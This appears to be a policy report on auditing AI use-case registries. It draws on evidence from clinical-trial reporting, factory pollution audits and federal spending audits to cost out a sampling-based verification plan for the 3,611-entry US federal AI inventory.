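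DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019. They found no record that it had fined anyone or taken any other enforcement action. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance "without having to resort to legal action". The share of trials reported on time had been flat since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues conclude that lack of enforcement probably explains the poor compliance. This is plausible, but there was no period with fines for comparison.

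An unenforced law still seems to be better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that were almost all outside the US law. By October 2020, only 1.6% had results posted in line with the World Health Organization's recommended practice. The gap between that and the 40.9% in the US count is very large, though it overstates the law's effect because the two counts cover different sponsors and use different standards.

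### Reminders, rankings and warning letters

The cheapest response to a late report is an email. In a randomised test that Applied Clinical Trials reported in 2014, researchers emailed the people responsible for finished trials with missing results. The email looked like a survey asking why they had not posted the results, and it mentioned the legal requirement to do so.

| Time since the email | Trials with results posted, email sent | Trials with results posted, no email |
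|---|---|---|
| Three months | 19% | 13% |
| Six months | 24% | 14% |

*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (2025) describes a similar test on the German trial register, where 11% of investigators who got an email completed a draft registration within five weeks, compared with 4% of those who got none.

These are good results for something that costs almost nothing, but 76% of the trials in the first test still had no results six months after a reminder. An email can prompt someone who forgot or didn't know the rule, but it gives no new reason to comply to someone who knows the rule and would rather not. The test can't show how many of the 76% went unreported for that reason, because some trials would have needed weeks of work to prepare their results. The survey format may also have been partly a mild threat, since it showed recipients that somebody had noticed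 the missing results.

A registry operator can use reminders to decide which late reporters to audit. It sends two, a month apart, and offers help with the form. The bodies that still haven't replied are much better audit targets than the original group, because most of those that just forgot will have reported by then.

Public rankings add some embarrassment. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, lists overdue US trials and ranks the sponsors. It was still running in November 2026 and notes that the FDA does not publicly track compliance. DeVito and colleagues published their tracking method in February 2018, and on-time reporting stayed flat for most of the next year and a half. In the US, naming sponsors without penalising them appears to have achieved little in that time.

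The European version went better. According to the report cards study, campaigners used a similar tracker to press for change, policymakers and others eventually demanded it, and research institutions then improved quickly. The ranking gave people with power over the institutions something specific to ask about. This may also explain why some US agencies published AI inventories soon after researchers named those without one, since agencies answer to the White House and Congress.

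There is similar evidence from Maharashtra, another Indian state. Since 2017 it has published ratings of large plants from one star to five, based on the government's own tests of particulate emissions. J-PAL reports that in the pilot, a public rating made a plant more likely to receive a legally actionable letter from the regulator. The ratings may therefore have put as much pressure on the regulator as on the plants. An operator that publishes a list of faults in an AI registry should also send it to whoever can act on it, such as an inspector general or a parliamentary committee.

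The FDA now writes to sponsors that fail to report. Russo reported two such letters in October 2026, which are too few to show whether letters work, and more than 1,500 trials were unreported in 2019. The FDA's 2018 draft guidance promised several notices before any fine. That is reasonable for a first offence, but a sponsor can only take a notice seriously if it believes a fine will follow.

Most AI registry operators can't fine anyone, but they can attach the audit finding to the entry, with the reporting body's reply, and keep it there until someone fixes the fault. They can also audit the same body again the next year, and refer a false entry about a high-impact system to a regulator. An honest mistake should lead only to a correction, or staff will learn to hide mistakes. A checker can usually tell whether a mistake was honest by asking for the correction, because a body that erred by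 accident has little reason to refuse.

### Whether audits drive voluntary reporters away

Governments and companies can leave most policy databases and reporting schemes at any time, so an operator may fear that strict checks will empty the registry. Nobody appears to have tested this properly on a voluntary registry. The nearest evidence is from Gujarat, where the law required plants to file audits but about three in ten didn't. Duflo and colleagues recorded how many plants in each group of their study filed.

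| Year | Plants in the new system | Plants that hired their own auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, before the experiment | 72% | 69% |
| 2009 | 70% | 74% |
| 2010 | 70% | 64% |

Neither difference during the experiment is statistically significant. The 2009 figures are consistent with anything from a 12-point fall to a 4-point rise, and the 2010 figures with anything from a 2-point fall to a 15-point rise. So the stricter audits probably didn't drive many plants away, at least by the second year. But plants got these audits free instead of paying for their own, and the saving may have offset some of their reluctance. Plants that stopped filing also risked closure, a risk companies don't face if they stop filing Hiroshima reports.

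In the same study, Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants avoided submitting audits under the old system. The drop in pollution was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when they looked only at plants that had filed. If that pattern holds for AI, the companies with the worst practices will be the first to leave, and many will never have joined. Nash points out that firms can enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining. Similarly, an AI developer can benefit from the industry's reputation for openness while publishing nothing itself.

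There is little direct evidence from AI on whether stricter checks discourage participation. The warnings about making the Hiroshima reports stricter are predictions and opinions. The number of reports rose from 24 in late November 2025 to 60 a year later, even though version 2.0 had added some basic checks, but these are far milder than an audit. xAI skipped the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, but there is no evidence that the grading was the reason.

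A registry can also become more accurate when some companies leave it. Suppose 60 companies each file a report and 12 of the reports contain a false claim. The operator announces random audits, and ten companies withdraw, six with false claims and four honest ones that can't spare the staff for an audit. The share of reports with a false claim falls from 20% to 12%, but the registry no longer covers the four honest companies.

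The operator can pay for the audits, keep them to a couple of hours for small firms, and tell companies in advance what evidence the auditor will ask for. It can also keep the old reports of companies that leave, marked with the date of withdrawal, to discourage leaving and let readers ask why a company left.

Agencies can't withdraw from a compulsory registry, but audits give them one more reason to leave tools out of it. Auditors should therefore take part of their sample from outside the registry, for example from contracts for AI products.

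An operator can also measure the deterrent effect of audits. Before the next reporting round, it tells a randomly chosen half of the reporting bodies that their entries may be audited and tells the other half nothing. It then compares how many in each group file again and how many entries they submit. With 60 Hiroshima reports, the test would detect only a very large effect, but with the 513 organisations in the Dutch register, it could give a useful answer in a year.

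## A worked verification plan for a registry of 3,600 entries

In March 2026 GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had left some of its staff's uses of AI out of its AI inventory. GAO recommended a thorough quality assurance process for the entries, and the IRS agreed. OMB could set up a similar process for the whole 2025 inventory, which has 3,611 entries, 445 of them high-impact. Auditing every entry would be too expensive, but about one and a half full-time staff could do a useful amount of checking in a year.

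### What the plan costs

The hours in the table are assumptions. The total also assumes that a staff hour costs $80 and that one person works 1,600 hours a year.

| Step | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and run the automatic checks | 3,611 entries | | 120 |
| Read the entries those checks flag | 360 entries | 0.25 | 90 |
| Compare high-impact entries with a document | 445 entries | 2 | 890 |
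| Check a random sample by hand | 130 entries | 4 | 520 |
| Check entries that left the high-impact group by hand | 44 entries | 4 | 176 |
| Look for contracts with no entry | 50 contracts | 2 | 100 |
| Repeat some of the hand checks | 35 entries | 4 | 140 |
| Repeat some of the document comparisons | 45 entries | 2 | 90 |
| Settle disputes and publish | | | 300 |
| Total | | | 2,426 |

That comes to about $194,000, or $54 per entry, excluding the agencies' own time. If each of the 174 hand checks takes an office two hours, agencies will spend about 350 hours on them.

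The document comparisons are the largest item. If they take four hours each instead of two, the total rises to about 3,400 hours, so someone should time the first 20 before OMB fixes the budget.

### Automatic checks on every entry

The script first checks for blanks, impossible dates, likely duplicates and promises with no due date. It then counts repeated answers. A reviewer can judge every copy of a stock sentence by reading it once, so the table allows only 15 minutes for each flagged entry.

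Another useful check is to compare the new file with last year's. OMB requires agencies to list a discontinued use one more time in the next inventory, marked as retired. If a use was in operation last year and has no entry this year, the agency should explain why. The omission may be legitimate, since agencies can remove uses that no longer meet the inclusion rules.

### One document for each high-impact entry

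Before opening any documents, the checkers agree on five fields to test: whether the tool is AI, its stage of development, its vendor, whether it involves personal information, and whether staff rely on its output for decisions. They can check the first three against a contract and the fourth against a privacy assessment. For the fifth, they usually need to ask the office.

OMB's form already has fields for a link to the privacy assessment, if it is public, and for the name of the system that has security approval. The 2024 form also had a field for contract numbers, but Das and colleagues show that the 2025 form has one for the vendor's name instead. For the 249 high-impact entries that link to a 2024 entry, checkers can look for the contract numbers there. For the other 196, they have to ask the agency.

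The Department of Homeland Security has tried regular comparisons of its spending data. Mismatches in its contract and grant data fell from 38% to 4% in under two years after it began reviewing them every quarter, according to its inspector general's *DHS Has Made Progress in Meeting DATA Act Requirements But Challenges Remain*. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have helped.

### A random sample of the other 3,166

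The checker puts the remaining entries in random order and takes the first 100. For each, they ask the office about the five fields, watch someone use the tool on a video call and record the evidence. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* counts only 1,818 uses as deployed or in pilot, so about half of the sampled tools won't be running, and checking those should be quicker.

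If an office doesn't reply, the checker should record that and not replace the entry with another. Offices with something to hide may be less likely to answer, and replacing them would make the error rate look too low.

An entry is wrong if any of its five fields is wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 20%, and its margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

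Here p is the share of checked entries that are wrong, and n is the number checked. The margin of error is roughly twice the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or about 8 percentage points. The true error rate is therefore probably between 12% and 28%, or between about 385 and 880 of the 3,166 entries. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, so reducing it to 4 points would require another 300, at a cost of $96,000. OMB would probably rewrite the same questions and follow up with the same agencies whether the rate was 16% or 24%, so 100 checks are enough.

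Federal auditors have aimed for more precision. A 2014 law, the DATA Act, made agencies publish their spending in a standard format and made inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, audit samples of it. Their council's manual is CIGIE's *Inspectors General Guide to Compliance under the DATA Act* (2020). It sets a margin of 5 points and a maximum sample of 385 records, which is enough even if half the records are wrong, the hardest case to measure. For shorter lists, it gives a correction:

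sample = 385 ÷ (1 + 384 ÷ N)

N is the number of entries in the list. The correction matters because each check covers a larger share of a short list. For 3,166 entries, the result is 344 checks, which would take 1,376 hours.

GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2022) collected the results of the 2021 audits. Accuracy error rates were 5% or less at 26 of 56 agencies and above 30% at 10. Those rates are averages across fields, so the share of entries with at least one error would be much higher. If each of five fields is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 23% of entries have at least one error. An operator could truthfully publish either figure for the same file, so it has to state which one it is using.

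A different formula gives the chance that a sample finds any faulty entries at all:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the true share of faulty entries. Each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a sound entry, and the sample finds no faults only if every entry checked is sound. If 5% of entries are faulty, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are faulty, it takes about 300 checks to have the same chance.

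The detection formula assumes that checkers notice every fault in the entries they check. If they notice only half, the 60 checks find a fault about 78% of the time. If 100 checks find no errors, the margin formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right for a sample. The detection formula gives a true error rate that is probably below 3%, so the registry could still contain 95 faulty entries.

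The sample is too small to rank agencies. The VA has 152 entries outside the high-impact group, so only about five would be in the sample.

### One rate for the whole registry

The document comparisons will miss some errors that hand checks find, so the two rates can't simply be averaged. GAO had this problem with the first round of spending audits. Inspectors general had used different methods, so GAO concluded it could not project an error rate for the whole government.

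The answer is to check 30 of the high-impact entries by hand as well, chosen at random. Thirty are enough because high-impact entries make up only 12.3% of the registry. Suppose 9 of the 30 (30%) are wrong:

registry error rate = 0.877 × 20% + 0.123 × 30% = 21%

Each group's rate counts in proportion to its share of the registry. The margin is about 7 points.

The 30 entries also show how many errors the documents fail to reveal. If the documents revealed errors in only six of the nine wrong entries, then finding 90 wrong entries among all 445 would suggest a true total of about 135. A ratio based on nine entries is rough, but it is better than assuming the documents reveal every error.

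### Back-checks

A second person repeats 35 of the 174 hand checks without seeing the first checker's conclusions. The Gujarat experiment used the same share, one in five. The second person also repeats 45 of the document comparisons.

In the sample of 100, this means back-checking 16 of the 80 entries that passed and 4 of the 20 that failed. If the second person finds an error in one of the 16, and the same share of all 80 have missed errors, then five more entries are wrong. The estimated error rate rises from 20% to 25%.

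One reversal moves the estimate by 5 points, so the back-check can't correct the rate precisely and is better used to decide whether to trust the first checker. If the second person reverses two or more of the 16, someone else should recheck the fields in question in all 80.

### Contracts with no entry

None of these checks detects an agency that files nothing. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. Its first inventory, in March 2026, had seven entries.

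OMB now requires an agency that uses no AI to notify it by email and post a notice on its website. In a few hours, a clerk can therefore list every agency that has neither an inventory nor a notice. To find missing tools at agencies that do report, the checker first removes contracts that the rules exempt or that belong on the separate form for common office software. The checker then draws 50 of the remaining contracts for AI products at random and looks for the matching entries. If five have none, the estimated gap is 10%, give or take about 8 percentage points.

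### How large the penalty has to be

An audit deters a false entry only if the expected penalty is greater than the gain:

penalty > gain ÷ chance of being caught

If OMB audits one entry in 20, an official who files 20 false entries gets caught about once. To deter this, that one penalty has to outweigh the gains from all 20. If each false entry saves an office 50 hours of paperwork, the penalty would have to take up more than 1,000 hours of the office's time.

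The random sample covers only one in 32 of the lower-impact entries, so to deter false entries the penalty would have to be 32 times the gain, or 64 times if the hand check catches only half of them. No registry operator is likely to impose a penalty that large. Raising the chance of being caught where an agency has the most to gain is much more practical.

The plan includes a hand check of all 44 linked uses that left the top group between 2024 and 2025, because an agency that moves a use out of the group avoids nine questions and the minimum risk practices. If every such move is checked, a penalty only slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter unjustified ones. OMB could publish the finding, put the use back in the group and make the agency do the overdue work.

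The formula assumes that officials know the odds and weigh them rationally. Danish taxpayers declared more income after receiving a letter threatening an audit, so a warning may have a larger effect than the formula predicts.

### Publishing the results

The headline result should include what the checkers tested and how sure they are, as in "An estimated 21% of entries have at least one error in five tested fields (95% confidence, range 14% to 28%)." CIGIE also has auditors list any test they skipped and explain why. OMB should publish the results for the 44 targeted entries separately.

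CIGIE counts a missing required answer as inaccurate. For an AI registry, it is better to leave blanks out of the error rate, because the script has already counted them in all 3,611 entries and because readers can see that an answer is missing but can't see that one is wrong.

OMB should test the same five fields in the same way each year so that the results can be compared. GAO warned that the 2021 spending audits could not be directly compared with earlier ones, partly because the methods had changed. Even with consistent methods, a fall from 20 errors in 100 to 12 in 100 could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points.

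Each entry also needs a status and a date.

| Status | What the reader can assume | Entries, about |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | Nobody has compared the entry with anything outside the registry | 3,020 |
| Compared with a document | A contract or privacy assessment agrees with the tested fields, or the entry lists the differences | 415 |
| Checked by hand | Someone has asked the office and looked at the evidence | 174 |

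About 84% of entries would have the first status. Its label should state that roughly one in five such entries is likely to have an error, which is more useful to readers than "unverified". If a checker finds no document, the entry should record that and keep the first status. Blank answers also need a label. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside copy of the 2025 file, shows blank safeguard answers as "not stated" so that readers don't take them for a "no".

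When an agency corrects an entry, the version history should record one of a few reasons:

- the office made a mistake
- the question was unclear
- the tool changed
- a source outside the agency was wrong
- the answer was false and the office has no explanation

OMB can use these reasons to see what to fix. In the 2019 spending audits, inspectors general found that the definition of a contract's start date was ambiguous across the government, and the Treasury reworded it in March 2020. In 2021, 41 of 57 inspectors general reported some errors that their agencies could not control. CIGIE keeps such errors in the error rate, because the public sees a wrong figure either way, but lists them separately so that agencies aren't blamed for them.

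### A voluntary registry

If agencies could leave the registry, the largest penalty OMB could threaten would be the loss of whatever a listing is worth to them. With one entry in 20 audited, a listing would have to be worth more than 20 times the gain from a false entry to deter false entries, which seems unlikely.

OMB would do better to drop the penalties and offer a "checked by hand" label to any body that asks for an audit. It should still draw its random sample from all entries, because the bodies that volunteer probably have the most accurate ones.

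Real voluntary registries are usually much smaller and so easier to verify. For the 60 Hiroshima reports, CIGIE's formula gives a sample of 52, so the operator may as well check all 60. At four hours each, that would take 240 hours.

### A company's promise instead of a system

A contract can show who sold a tool, but rarely whether a company tests its models before release. We assume it takes 16 hours to find evidence for or against one promise.

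The back-check also has to be larger. Two raters disagreed on about a quarter of the scores for the White House commitments, so two people should score every promise independently. At 32 hours per promise, the 890 hours for document comparisons would cover only 27 promises. The operator should choose the ones that would do the most harm if broken and publish the results as "kept", "broken" or "no public evidence found". An error rate would mean little, because most promises would probably fall into the third group.

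### Secret entries

OMB lets agencies withhold some uses from the public file, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency or violations of the law. A field on the submission form marks the withheld uses, so OMB can count them.

OMB can still choose the sample if each agency gives it a list of code numbers with no descriptions. OMB picks numbers at random, the agency's inspector general checks those entries, and a second cleared person does the back-checks. OMB then publishes only how many entries each agency withheld, how many the inspector general checked and how many were wrong. Agencies must already publish a similar count, the number of risk requirements they waive for withheld uses.

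Inspectors general already examine how agencies govern AI. In May 2026, USDA OIG (2026) made four recommendations after an inspection, and the Agriculture Department accepted them. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general asked the agency to classify its high-impact uses better. But inspectors general work for the agencies they inspect, so one from another agency should do the back-checks.

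### A budget of one person

Suppose one person runs the registry and can spend half the year, or 800 hours, on checking it. The automatic checks take 210 hours and should stay, because they cover every entry. The random sample shrinks to 60 entries drawn from the whole registry, which takes 240 hours. A sample of that size still has a 95% chance of including at least one entry with a fault that affects 5% of the registry, but the margin of error on a 20% error rate grows to about 10 percentage points.

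With 100 hours set aside for disputes and publication, 250 hours remain, which is enough to compare each of 125 high-impact entries with a document. The checker should start with entries that leave potential impacts blank or whose classification has changed.

One person can't back-check their own work, so the operator could swap 12 entries with someone who runs another registry. The swap would take each of them about 48 hours. If the budget doesn't cover this, the checker should drop 24 document comparisons to make room.

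### Which check catches which fault

The costs below use the plan's assumptions. The evidence is strongest for checks that researchers have tested in other fields, but nobody has run a randomised trial of any of them on an AI registry.

| Fault | Best check | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Script that counts required answers | Minutes per run, once written | Strong, because it is a direct count |
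| Empty answer | Search for repeated text, then a reader | 15 minutes per flagged entry | Good for copied sentences, none for reworded ones |
| Duplicate | Record linkage, then a reader | 15 minutes per flagged entry | Good, though reviewers rejected about 9% of the pairs proposed between two years |
| Padding | Question to the office that runs the tool | 4 hours per entry | Weak, from a few cases |
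| Drift | Comparison with last year's file and a contract | 2 hours per entry | Moderate, from documented cases in the US inventory |
| Absent entry | Search from contracts back to the registry | 2 hours per contract | Weak, from individual omissions |
| False entry, honest mistake | Comparison with a document | 2 hours per entry | Moderate, from nursing home payrolls and DHS spending data |
| False entry, deliberate | Random audit by a checker the operator picks and pays, with back-checks | About 5 hours per entry | Strong for factories in a randomised trial, untested for AI |
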